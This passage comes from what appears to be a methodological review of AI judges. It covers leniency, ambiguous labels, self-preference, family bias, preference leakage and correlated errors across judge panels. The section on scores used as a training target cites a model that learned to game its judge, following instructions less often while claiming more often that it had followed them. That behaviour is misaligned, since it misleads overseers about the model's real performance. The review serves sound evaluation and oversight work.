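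*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google recommends using separate evaluators that each score one criterion, so that polished writing has less influence on the score for accuracy. Lukassen's group tested a version of this on eight typed decision models, asking about six criteria separately and averaging the answers. The average bias fell in one model, stayed the same in another and rose slightly or moderately in the other six.

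*Auditing the Judge* estimates the strength of each bias and subtracts its effect from the verdict, without retraining the judge. EconoTimes reports that this corrected about 31.8% of the preference shifts caused by bias.

### Leniency

Leniency can be the most serious bias in safety tests because the rare bad output matters most there. The judges of student feedback described earlier missed three-quarters of the invalid comments and still had high raw agreement. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* reports that majority voting among several lenient judges helped only slightly. It recommends a minority veto, which treats an output as suspect if even a few judges reject it.

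Suppose each of three judges rejects 25% of bad outputs and 4% of good ones, and their errors are unrelated. A majority vote rejects 16% of the bad outputs, fewer than a single judge would. If one rejection is enough, the panel rejects 58% of the bad outputs, but also 12% of the good ones. Real judges share many errors, so adding judges under this second rule would catch fewer additional bad outputs than the example suggests.

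The prompt can also make a judge more lenient. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the worked examples given to a judge of answers about videos. The judge accepted more answers than people did when most of the examples were acceptances, but its acceptance rate stayed close to theirs when most were rejections. A team that copies its examples from a dataset of mostly correct answers could therefore inflate its model's score without noticing. Using equal numbers of accepted and rejected examples takes almost no extra effort.

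### When more than one label is right

All these measures depend on the human labels. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* criticizes audits of judges for treating those labels as true without checking them. Labels can be mistaken, and some items have more than one reasonable label. A joke about a politician, for example, might be offensive under one fair reading of the instructions and harmless under another. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) shows that forcing people to choose a single label for such items can lead evaluators to pick the wrong judge.

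Suppose a test set has 80 clear items and 20 ambiguous ones, for which both "acceptable" and "unacceptable" are reasonable labels. Raters who must choose one label call all 20 acceptable. Judge P gets every clear item right but calls the ambiguous ones unacceptable, so it agrees with the raters 80% of the time. Judge Q calls the ambiguous items acceptable but gets 10 clear ones wrong, so it agrees 90% of the time. Evaluators who pick the judge with the higher agreement will choose Q, even though it made 10 real mistakes and P made none.

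The study proposes letting raters mark every label they consider reasonable, then measuring the judge against that set. In the example, P would score 100% and Q 90%. In the study's experiments, judges chosen by the usual methods performed up to about a third worse than those chosen this way.

Accepting several labels helps evaluators choose a judge, but it doesn't determine which number to publish. P would report 20 more unacceptable outputs than the forced labels do, and both counts are defensible. Evaluators could publish the range or write a rule for ambiguous cases before grading begins. For a safety test, that rule might count an output as unacceptable if it is unacceptable under any reasonable reading.

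Sometimes each rater is certain, but groups of raters disagree. In *Jury Duty*, Joty (2026) compared American and mainland Chinese raters on 626 pairings of images and prompts about food, fashion and architecture. Each group was internally consistent, with reliability scores of 0.86 and 0.74. But the two groups' ratings on the main evaluation question had a correlation of −0.12, so one group's ratings barely helped predict the other's. The benchmark deliberately includes items that divide the groups, so ordinary tasks would probably show less disagreement.

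A judge could match the average of the two groups' labels without reflecting either group's opinion. The six models tested tended to favor one culture's norms, and telling them to answer as a person from a particular culture only partly helped. Joty recommends reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately.

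## Whether a judge is independent of the model it judges

An AI judge is most likely to favor a model it has some connection with. The judge may be grading its own answers, or those of a model that belongs to the same family or learned from related data. The judged model's developer may have used the judge's scores to train the model or to pick it from several versions, or may choose and run the judge. Each connection distorts scores differently and needs its own check.

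### Judges that grade their own answers

Much of the research on self-preference builds on Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles, then showed each model pairs of summaries and asked which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those by the other models and by people with 73.5% accuracy. The models also tended to prefer their own summaries. If two models agreed on quality, the average confidence with which each preferred its own summary to the other's would add up to 100%, but for every pair of models the total was higher.

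To test whether models favor their own text because they recognize it, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries. Both became more than 90% accurate, and the better a model recognized its own summaries, the more it favored them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same correlation. The researchers acknowledged that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. A model can also prefer text it wrote without recognizing it.

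A judge may often pick its own answers because they are better, not because it is biased. Suppose two judges each compare 100 of their own answers with a rival's. The first is a strong model whose answers are better in 80 cases, and it picks its own 82 times. The second is a weak model whose answers are better in 20 cases, and it picks its own 40 times. The weak model is more biased, even though the strong one has about twice its win rate. It gave itself 20 more wins than it should have, compared with 2 for the strong model.

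*Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference as the difference between a judge's verdicts and those of a reference judge. Researchers can also have the judge choose between its own answer and another model's when the two are equally good. A fair judge would pick its own about half the time. Both methods require researchers to know how good the answers are.

### How much of the preference is bias

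When a question has a verifiable answer, researchers can check whether a judge is right to prefer its own response. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested 11 judges on math, code and multiple-choice questions, looking at cases where exactly one of two answers was correct. When the largest Qwen2.5 model preferred its own math answer, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still preferred it 86% of the time.

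Both figures can be true because a strong model makes few mistakes. Suppose the model's own answer is correct on 100 questions and the rival's is correct on 5. If the model picks its own answer on 98 of the 100 and on 4 of the 5, it is right 96% of the time when it favors itself, even though it missed four of its five mistakes.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, questioned whether figures like that 86% measure self-preference. A judge that got a question wrong may prefer its own wrong answer only because it doesn't know enough to recognize the right one. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge prefers that answer to the right one just as often, authorship can't explain the preference.

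Across 37,448 comparisons, the judge's uncertainty about hard questions explained an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the 2024 summary experiments and controlled for this uncertainty, the effect reversed, and GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summaries than those of other models.

For some models, the remaining gap is larger than the average suggests. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the largest Qwen2.5 model chose its own wrong answers with an average probability of 62%, compared with about 43% for other models' wrong answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, the gap was 23 percentage points.

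The finding also doesn't make it safe for a model to grade itself. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges do little better than chance when grading answers to questions they got wrong themselves. All of a model's own mistakes are on such questions, while some of another model's mistakes will be on questions the judge can answer. A judge will therefore tend to miss more of its own errors, even if it has no special preference for its own text.

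This may explain part of a result in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), in which judges read programs and decided whether each would pass particular tests. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to miss a failure in its own programs as in those of unrelated models. It was right on 97% of the tests overall, so the ratio compares two small error rates. But the criteria were entirely objective, so a precise rubric doesn't remove the problem.

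Open-ended questions have no answer key, so Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, used pairs of answers of equal quality. Two AI judges scored 20 other models' answers to 100 questions, and answers within a quarter of a point out of ten counted as equal. In one pair, both answers recommended cleaning a showerhead by fastening a bag of vinegar around it, and they scored 9.25 and 9.375. The researchers measured how often each model picked its own answer in both orders of presentation. They then subtracted a baseline, which was how often it picked a given answer when two other models had written the pair.

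Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers and three showed no clear preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, 31 percentage points above its baseline, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, 23 points below its baseline.

These figures depend on whether the answers were equal in quality. When three experts grouped 1,000 of them by quality, concentrating on close cases, their groupings matched the automatic ones 80% of the time. The baseline also doesn't remove a judge's general preference for a style. It counts each of the two other models' answers in turn, so a preference for one of them cancels out. A judge that likes bullet points and uses them would therefore seem to favor itself.

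Either way, the model scores its own answers better than other judges do. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured that gap directly. Eight recent models answered 620 questions from practicing doctors, then each model ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who wrote them. The bias is the average rank the other seven judges gave an answer minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the others place an answer 4th on average and the model that wrote it places it 2nd, the bias is +2.

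All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places. This bias was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol but only 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B. Claude Opus 5 chose its own answer in 99.4% of comparisons, but the other judges also ranked its answers highly, so its bias was 0.97.

This design can't show who was right, and physicians had not finished reviewing the answers. A model that favors one treatment will both recommend it and rank it highly. The ranking may reflect sound medical judgment, but it isn't independent evidence for the recommendation.

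Results also vary between models. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), three of ten judges scored their own outputs significantly higher and two scored them significantly lower, but the apparent self-preference disappeared after the study controlled for other factors. Telling judges who wrote an output has a separate effect on their scores. As with length bias, no single score deduction would suit every judge.

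Asking the judge to reason before its verdict doesn't reliably reduce self-preference. It reduced the preference for wrong answers in Chen's study, but Roytburg's group found mixed results with their control in place, and in Yang's study it sometimes made self-preference slightly stronger. Yang and colleagues had more success when the judge picked a winner on each of five qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and the majority decided the verdict. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four models that strongly favored themselves.

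### Judges from the same family

Using a related model as the judge prevents a model from grading itself, but the two may still share habits. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models in 9,312 comparisons, none of which involved a judge's own answers. The table shows each family's average win rate, counting a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the answers. The differences were calculated from unrounded figures.

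| Family that wrote the answer | Win rate from its own family's judge | Average win rate from the other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 |

Comparing different judges on the same family's answers shows how much each judge favors its own family, without differences in answer quality affecting the result. By this measure, the Qwen and Yi judges favor their own families equally. Comparing one judge's win rates across families is misleading because Qwen's answers were the strongest overall and Yi's the weakest. On that comparison, the Qwen judge gives Qwen answers a win rate 16 points higher than it gives other families' answers, while the Yi judge shows no such preference for Yi answers.

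Familiarity may explain much of judges' preference for text from their own model family. Judges found each word or word fragment in that text about twice as predictable as in other text. Controlling for this predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although Awuni and colleagues don't claim that predictability causes the preference. Adding human verdicts as a measure of quality did not reduce the family effect.

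*Play Favorites* (2025) separates self-preference from family preference with a regression, which *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) also sets out. In simplified notation, judge j's score for an output is

score = α + δⱼ + βⱼ·h + γⱼ·(own output) + λ·(same family) + η + ε

Here h is the human score for the output, δⱼ and βⱼ describe how the judge normally turns quality into a score, and η adjusts for the aspect of quality being scored. Each bracket is 1 if its description fits and 0 if it doesn't, and the judge's own outputs count only in the first. γⱼ is the extra score the judge gives its own outputs, and λ is the extra score it gives outputs from other models in its family. α is a constant, and ε is random error. GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models in their families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*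 (2026) also found signs of family preference among Qwen-based judges of images and text.

A judge from the same family as a model it evaluates can still help put models in the right order. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, used Claude, Gemini and GPT models to judge responses, including some from their own families. In a regression on 7,489 verdicts, judges were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own family. Adjusting for this did not substantially change the comparison between models. Using one judge from each family may have helped, because their preferences partly offset each other.

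### Preference leakage through training data

Developers often train a small model on answers written by a larger one. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that a judge can favor a model trained on answers from the judge itself or from a related model. The judge and the trained model can have different names and makers, so the connection is easy to overlook.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, producing three "students" that differed only in their teacher. They did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. The teachers then judged pairs of students on two benchmarks.

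The preference leakage score measures how far a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate across both teachers, as a share of that average. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. If the students were equally good and the teachers equally biased, that score would mean each student won about 62% of the time when its own teacher judged and 38% when the other did.

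The score fell as the connection between the judge and the source of the training data became more distant.

| Source of the student's training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model from the judge's series | 8.9% |
| A model from a different series in the same family | 2.8% |

When GPT-4o and Llama were the two teachers, the score was close to zero. That could mean that neither judge was biased or that both favored the same student, because the score only measures disagreement between them.

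The judges identified their students' answers with accuracy around chance, so recognition is an unlikely explanation here. A small classifier trained for the task got 82% right, so the answers did carry traces of the teacher. In a later test with GPT and Gemini, rewriting the answers to remove their distinctive style lowered the score from 17.5% to 9.0%.

Leakage increased with the share of training data that came from the judge, and Li and colleagues found no safe threshold. Evaluators therefore need to know where a model's training data came from, but developers often don't disclose this. When they don't, evaluators can have an unrelated judge score the same answers, or use human labels to check whether the judge errs more often for or against its suspected "student", a model trained on its output. In a test of the second method, one judge's bias toward its students was 17.8 points. Adjusting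 its scores with a held-out set of comparisons reduced the bias to 7.3 points, while changing the prompt or paraphrasing the answers did not help.

### Scores used as a training target

A developer can also make a judge and a model dependent by training the model to earn high scores from the judge. Every judge accepts some bad answers, and training reinforces any answer that scores well, including these, so the score can keep rising after quality has stopped improving. For example, the model that Liu and Wang trained on Rubric-ARM's scores followed instructions less often but claimed more often to have followed them.

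Correcting the judge with old human labels doesn't solve this. The earlier judge, with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, gives a score of 48% to a model that is right 30% of the time. Suppose training makes the model's wrong answers more persuasive without changing its accuracy, so the judge now rejects only half of them. The score rises to 62%, which the old correction turns into 53%, an apparent gain of 23 points even though the model's accuracy is still 30%.

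Selection has a similar effect, because a developer who scores many versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score is likely to keep a version that the judge overrates. Pombal and colleagues warn of a feedback loop when a model judges itself, in which its scores rise without the model getting better at the task.

Developers can check whether a model trained against a judge has really improved by scoring its outputs with a held-out judge, which had no part in training or selection, and having people label a fresh sample. If only the training judge's score rises, the improvement probably isn't real. The second judge is no longer held out once the developer uses it to choose between versions. It may also make the same mistakes as the training judge, so people still need to check some outputs.

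### Developers that choose and run the judge

Even a judge with no connection to the model can give a misleading result if the model's developer controls the evaluation. The developer can try several judges, prompts and settings, then publish the most favorable score. This selection can be unintentional, because a team is more likely to look for faults in the judge when its own model does badly.

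The choice of judge can change the result. In Awuni's study, replacing a panel balanced between model families with a different mix of judges changed 18.5% of the pairwise outcomes. Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored its own replies on the medical benchmark HealthBench about 4 points higher than a panel did. Across all the judges tested, self-preference distorted scores by up to 10 points.

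Readers can't tell from a published score how many judges the developer tried. Outsiders can check the result if the developer chooses the judge and prompt in advance, reports every configuration it tests and releases the outputs for others to score. Hiring an outside evaluator reduces the incentive to pick a favorable judge, but it doesn't make the judge independent. An outside organization that uses a GPT model to score other GPT models faces the same family bias as OpenAI would.

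### What independence costs

A judge is fully independent if it comes from a different family than any of the models it compares, played no part in training or selecting them, and is run by someone other than their developers. Few competent judges meet these conditions. For example, comparing the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rules out judges from all three families and leaves mostly weaker ones. Of the 20 models in Yang's study, 13 could identify the better of two very unequal answers at least 80% of the time, and only three of those 13 were close to neutral about their own answers.

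A neutral judge is of little use if it judges badly. Llama 3.2 3B appeared perfectly neutral in that study, but it almost never chose the same answer when the order of the two answers was swapped, and it got only 51% of the easy comparisons right. Chen and colleagues found that models that answer questions well also tend to judge answers well. On hard questions, a strong judge whose bias has been measured may therefore be more useful than an unrelated judge that can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

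Evaluators can also use one judge from each family and discard its verdicts on models from its own family. Models from different families are then scored by different sets of judges, so their scores depend partly on how strict those judges are. Suppose models A, B and C come from different families and are equally good. As a judge, A gives every answer 6 out of 10, while B and C give every answer 8. A's average is 8, but B and C each average 7, because only they were scored by A. Evaluators have to adjust for each judge's strictness, as *CAREBench* did in its regression.

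In Pombal's study, combining verdicts from judges in several model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. A panel helps less if its members make the same mistakes. If the only competent judges are related to the models under test, evaluators should concentrate their human labels on close comparisons between models from a judge's own family and models from other families, where a small bias is most likely to change the winner.

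## Whether two AI judges give two independent opinions

Evaluators often respond to one judge's errors by adding a second judge, or a panel, and taking the majority verdict. The mathematical argument for this is a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, every juror has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and the jurors decide independently. A majority vote then becomes more accurate as the jury grows, approaching 100%. Under these conditions, if AI judges are each right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of nine 90%.

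The theorem fails without independence. If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and always make the same mistakes, their majority vote is also right 70% of the time. Real panels fall between full independence and complete overlap, so the value of extra judges depends on how many mistakes they share.

### Three small judges against GPT-4

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made an influential case for panels when evaluators usually relied on GPT-4 alone. The researchers, from the AI company Cohere, combined three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Each judge decided whether an answer contained the information in a reference answer, and the majority vote decided the panel's verdict. The table shows agreement with human labels (kappa) on three sets of factual questions.

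| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best panel member | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets, but so did its best member. The panel's kappa was at most 0.014 higher than that member's, and it was slightly lower on HotpotQA. GPT-4's prompt also lowered its scores. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions to 0.725. These results show that small judges can do this task well, but they are weak evidence that voting helps.

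The panel had two clearer advantages. It treated the judged models more evenly, because its members' preferences for their own answers partly offset each other. On a harder version of HotpotQA, its error in estimating a model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across models, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone. It also cost a seventh to an eighth as much as GPT-4.

### Nine judges that count as two

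*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far a larger panel falls short of independence. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, read 1,000 sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset. For each pair, they decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A man plays guitar on a stage" is consistent with "A man performs for a crowd" but doesn't quite imply it. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

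Kohli then calculated the correlation between the errors of each pair of judges. The correlation is 0 if one judge's errors don't help predict the other's, and 1 if both judges are wrong on exactly the same items. The average over all 36 pairs was 0.391.

A formula from survey statistics converts this correlation into an effective number of judges, which is how many independent judges would carry the same information. If each judge's error has variance σ², the average of n independent judges has variance σ²/n. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the variance is (σ²/k)(1 + (k − 1)φ). Setting the two equal gives

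n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For Kohli's panel of nine judges, n is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Two such judges count as 2 / 1.391, or about 1.44, independent judges, and five count as 1.95. As the number of judges k grows, n approaches 1/φ, so any number of judges like these would count as fewer than 2.6.

Kohli also simulated nine judges. Each made the same kinds of mistakes as its real counterpart, at the same rates on easy, medium and hard items, but independently of the others. The table compares the results on MNLI, two other sentence datasets and RewardBench's pairs of answers.

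| Dataset | Effective number of judges | Panel's accuracy | Best member's accuracy | Accuracy if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel's lead over its best member on MNLI is too small to show that the panel is better, and on the other datasets the best member did better than the panel. But evaluators need human labels to find out which member is best. The average member was right on only 67.5% of the MNLI items, so a team without labels would still do better with the panel than with a judge picked at random.

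All nine judges agreed on 319 MNLI items and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. If the judges had been independent, a unanimous verdict would have been wrong only about once in 5,000 items. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, since the majority was wrong on 36.9% of the items where at least one judge dissented.

Kohli tried several ways to make the judges more independent. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature all left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered it to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. In each of the three most strongly correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60.

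More sophisticated ways of counting the votes didn't help much either. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2%, even though the weights came from human labels. Another method estimates each judge's reliability without labels, from how the judges agree and disagree. It lowered accuracy to 70.7%, since it can overrate judges that share mistakes.

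### How far the result carries

Some of the judges' shared errors may reflect ambiguous items rather than mistakes. All nine judges disagreed with the human majority on 51 MNLI items, and 36 of these were in the third of the dataset where people disagreed most. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer to the 51 items. But ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

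Nine is also an unrealistic standard, because people's errors are correlated too. Kohli estimated that ten people would count as 5.8 independent people on MNLI. The calculation drew each person's label independently, but their errors were still correlated because an ambiguous item makes everyone more likely to miss the majority answer. By the same formula, nine people would count as about 5.5, so a fairer comparison is between 2.2 and 5.5, which is still a large gap.

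Kohli's judges date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones are no more independent. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave the three sentence tasks to 32 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. Together, they were equivalent to 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 independent judges on the three tasks. Kohli's formula implies an average correlation between their errors of 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the nine older judges. Part of the increase may come from including several versions of the same model, such as four from the Kimi series.

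Li and colleagues also point out that the effective number depends on what evaluators want to know. A right-or-wrong score does not measure how people divided between the labels. When the goal was to reproduce that division, such as a split of 60%, 30% and 10%, the 32 judges did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. With more judges of the same kind, the figure would level off at 4.0 or below.

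In all these tasks, judges choose between fixed labels, and they may share fewer errors when they grade essays or code. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt counted as about 2.6 independent judges, but the panel still outperformed every individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Kohli found a much smaller difference on MNLI, with correlations of 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them.

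Asking one judge repeatedly adds even less. In their study of replacing judges, Yang and colleagues sampled the same model several times at a temperature of 0.7. For the Qwen3 models on LLMBar, the errors in the repeated verdicts correlated at 0.94 to 0.97. The smallest model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. Juries that mixed model families were also less accurate than they would have been if their members' errors were independent.

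### Why different models make the same mistakes

Models share errors when they answer questions as well as when they judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company.

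*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found, across 130 models, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The researchers compared models from different developers within five groups of similar ability. As with kappa, they subtracted chance agreement, which here is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy.

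The cause of this trend is still uncertain. Goel and colleagues found that harder questions explained little of it, and that it was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. If the trend continues, upgrading every judge on a panel could make the panel less diverse while making each judge more accurate.

Goel's group had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers without a reference answer. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A second judge from an unrelated company can therefore share the same mistakes as the first judge and the model they are scoring, and fail to catch them.

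### Two judges and 1,000 items

Suppose two judges each give the wrong verdict on 10% of 1,000 yes-or-no items. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 10% of 10% of the items, which is 10. If their errors have correlation φ, the probability that both are wrong is

p² + φ·p(1 − p)

Here p is each judge's error rate. If p is 0.1 and φ is 0.4, which is close to Kohli's average, the result is 0.01 + 0.036 = 0.046, or 46 items in 1,000.

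| Outcome | Independent judges | Correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 846 |
| One right, one wrong | 180 | 108 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 46 |
| Share of agreed verdicts that are wrong | 1.2% | 5.2% |

A yes-or-no item has only one wrong verdict, so two judges that are both wrong always agree. Comparing their verdicts therefore can't reveal the 46 errors they share. It reveals 54 of the first judge's 100 mistakes, compared with 90 if the judges' errors were independent. Even if a person settled every disagreement correctly, 46 wrong verdicts would remain instead of 10.

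The correlated judges also look more reliable, because they agree on 89% of the items while the independent judges agree on 82%. An evaluator who sees only the verdicts can't tell whether high agreement comes from accuracy or from shared mistakes. For example, two independent judges that were each wrong on 5.7% of the items would disagree on 108 items, as the correlated judges do, but would share only about three errors.

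### Choosing the panel and counting its votes

Evaluators who have human labels can look for judges that make different mistakes. Li and colleagues examined every panel of five or seven from their 32 models. The panel of the most accurate individual judges was never the most accurate panel. Replacing one or two of its members raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points, even though the replacements ranked 11th or lower on their own. The strong judges they replaced had mostly repeated the other members' mistakes. Some of the gain is probably luck, because the researchers used the same 1,000 items to pick the best of several thousand panels and to measure its accuracy.

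A majority vote can't settle a disagreement between two judges. One option is to accept an output only if both judges accept it, a rule that *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) extends to larger committees checking database queries. Suppose each judge accepts 10% of bad outputs and rejects 10% of good ones, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4 in both groups. The rule then accepts only 4.6% of the bad outputs but rejects 15.4% of the good ones, which may be a good trade in a safety test.

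A large panel that had to approve outputs unanimously would reject too many good ones. Jain and colleagues therefore tested a minority veto, which rejects an output if at least a few judges reject it, on their 14 judges of feedback on student programs. People had labeled the feedback from six of the models being judged. The researchers compared the share of comments that each method counted as valid with the share that people counted as valid. The table gives each method's largest error in percentage points.

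| Method | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote | 14.8 |
| Majority vote after repairing unreadable verdicts | 4.8 |
| Veto by any 4 of the 14 judges, after repairs | 2.8 |
| Correction fitted to human labels for five models | 1.2 |

Much of the improvement came from fixing the software. It had failed to match 9.7% of the verdicts to the comments they assessed, and repairs reduced this to 3.5%. With the repaired data, the veto beat a majority vote by only 2 points. The veto was much less sensitive to missing verdicts, which is useful for teams that can't repair them. But the researchers chose the threshold of four using the human labels for these same models, so the veto might do worse on new models.

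A small error in the total can also hide many wrong verdicts. The veto accepted 95.5% of the valid comments but rejected only 30.9% of the invalid ones. If 75 of 1,000 comments are invalid, as in this dataset, it accepts 52 of those and rejects 42 valid ones. These errors nearly cancel out, so the veto's estimate is 93.5% valid when the true figure is 92.5%. With the same error rates, a model with 80% valid comments would score about 90%. The veto can therefore estimate the total well for models like those used to tune it, but it identifies invalid comments poorly.

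All 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid comments, so no voting rule could have found every invalid comment. If the judges had been independent and each had missed 80%, only about 4% would have gone undetected by all 14.

The correction fitted to human labels applies the equation behind the Rogan-Gladen correction to every pairing of judge and model at once, rather than counting votes on individual comments. With 14 models and 14 judges, 196 acceptance rates are used to estimate 42 unknown values: each model's true share of valid comments and each judge's sensitivity and specificity. A computer searches for the values that best fit both these rates and the available human labels.

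Without any labels, the correction had an error of 15.8 points, worse than a majority vote. Labels for one model made it about as accurate as the veto, and labels for five reduced the error to 1.2 points. Comparing this with the veto's 2.8 points overstates the correction's advantage, because the 1.2 points is an average over six tests, each with one model held out, while the 2.8 points is the largest of six errors. The correction also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model, which was not true in the biology comparison described earlier.

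### What a second judge can and cannot supply

A second judge is most useful for finding doubtful items. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), four judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reviewed 300 conversations to decide whether a chatbot had taken a side. Each pair of judges disagreed on 10% to 22% of the conversations, mostly where the chatbot's position was ambiguous. Evaluators can use such disagreements to find unclear instructions or to choose which items to send to a person. They can also use a second judge from another model family to check whether one model's lead over another depends on the judge.

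Agreement between judges can't show whether they are too strict or too lenient. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 to score ten models' diagnoses of hospital patients. The three judges agreed so closely that the mean and median of their scores gave similar results. But all three were stricter than panels of medical experts, and adding a fourth judge with the same tendency would only have made their scores look better supported. The researchers found the difference by comparing the judges' scores with 300 expert scores, which they then used to calibrate the judges.

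Evaluators therefore need human labels for some of the items on which the judges agree. In the two-judge example, labeling only the disagreements would reveal 108 errors but none of the 46 errors the judges share. A random sample of 100 agreed items would contain about five shared errors, from which evaluators could estimate that the full set of agreed items contains between 20 and 100. More human labels would narrow that range, but a third AI judge might not.

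## Whether judges should know which system or treatment they are scoring

Even a judge with no ties to the models it scores can favor one of them if it is shown which model produced each output. A treatment label is anything that identifies the model, version or experimental condition that produced an output. Blinding means keeping such labels from the judge.

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests and wants to know whether the training worked. An AI judge reads 1,000 replies from before the training and 1,000 from after it, and marks each one as harmful or harmless. If each reply comes with a file path such as "after_safety_training/reply_017", the judge can tell which version wrote it. Replacing the path with a neutral name such as "reply K417" leaves the judge with only the text.

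Now suppose the training changed nothing, and each version gave 200 harmful replies. The unblinded judge wrongly flags 40 harmless replies from the old version and misses 40 harmful ones from the new version. It therefore reports 240 harmful replies before the training and 160 after, an apparent fall of a third. Yet the judge is right on 96% of the replies, its kappa is about 0.88, and it flags the correct total of 400. As with the false 60–40 win described earlier, these few errors distort the comparison so much because they all favor one side.

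### Labels change the scores of identical work

Researchers can isolate the effect of a label only if the outputs don't reveal their author in other ways. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* removed writing style by having models choose from a fixed list instead of writing. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200, such as one-sentence descriptions of a character or an event. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence.

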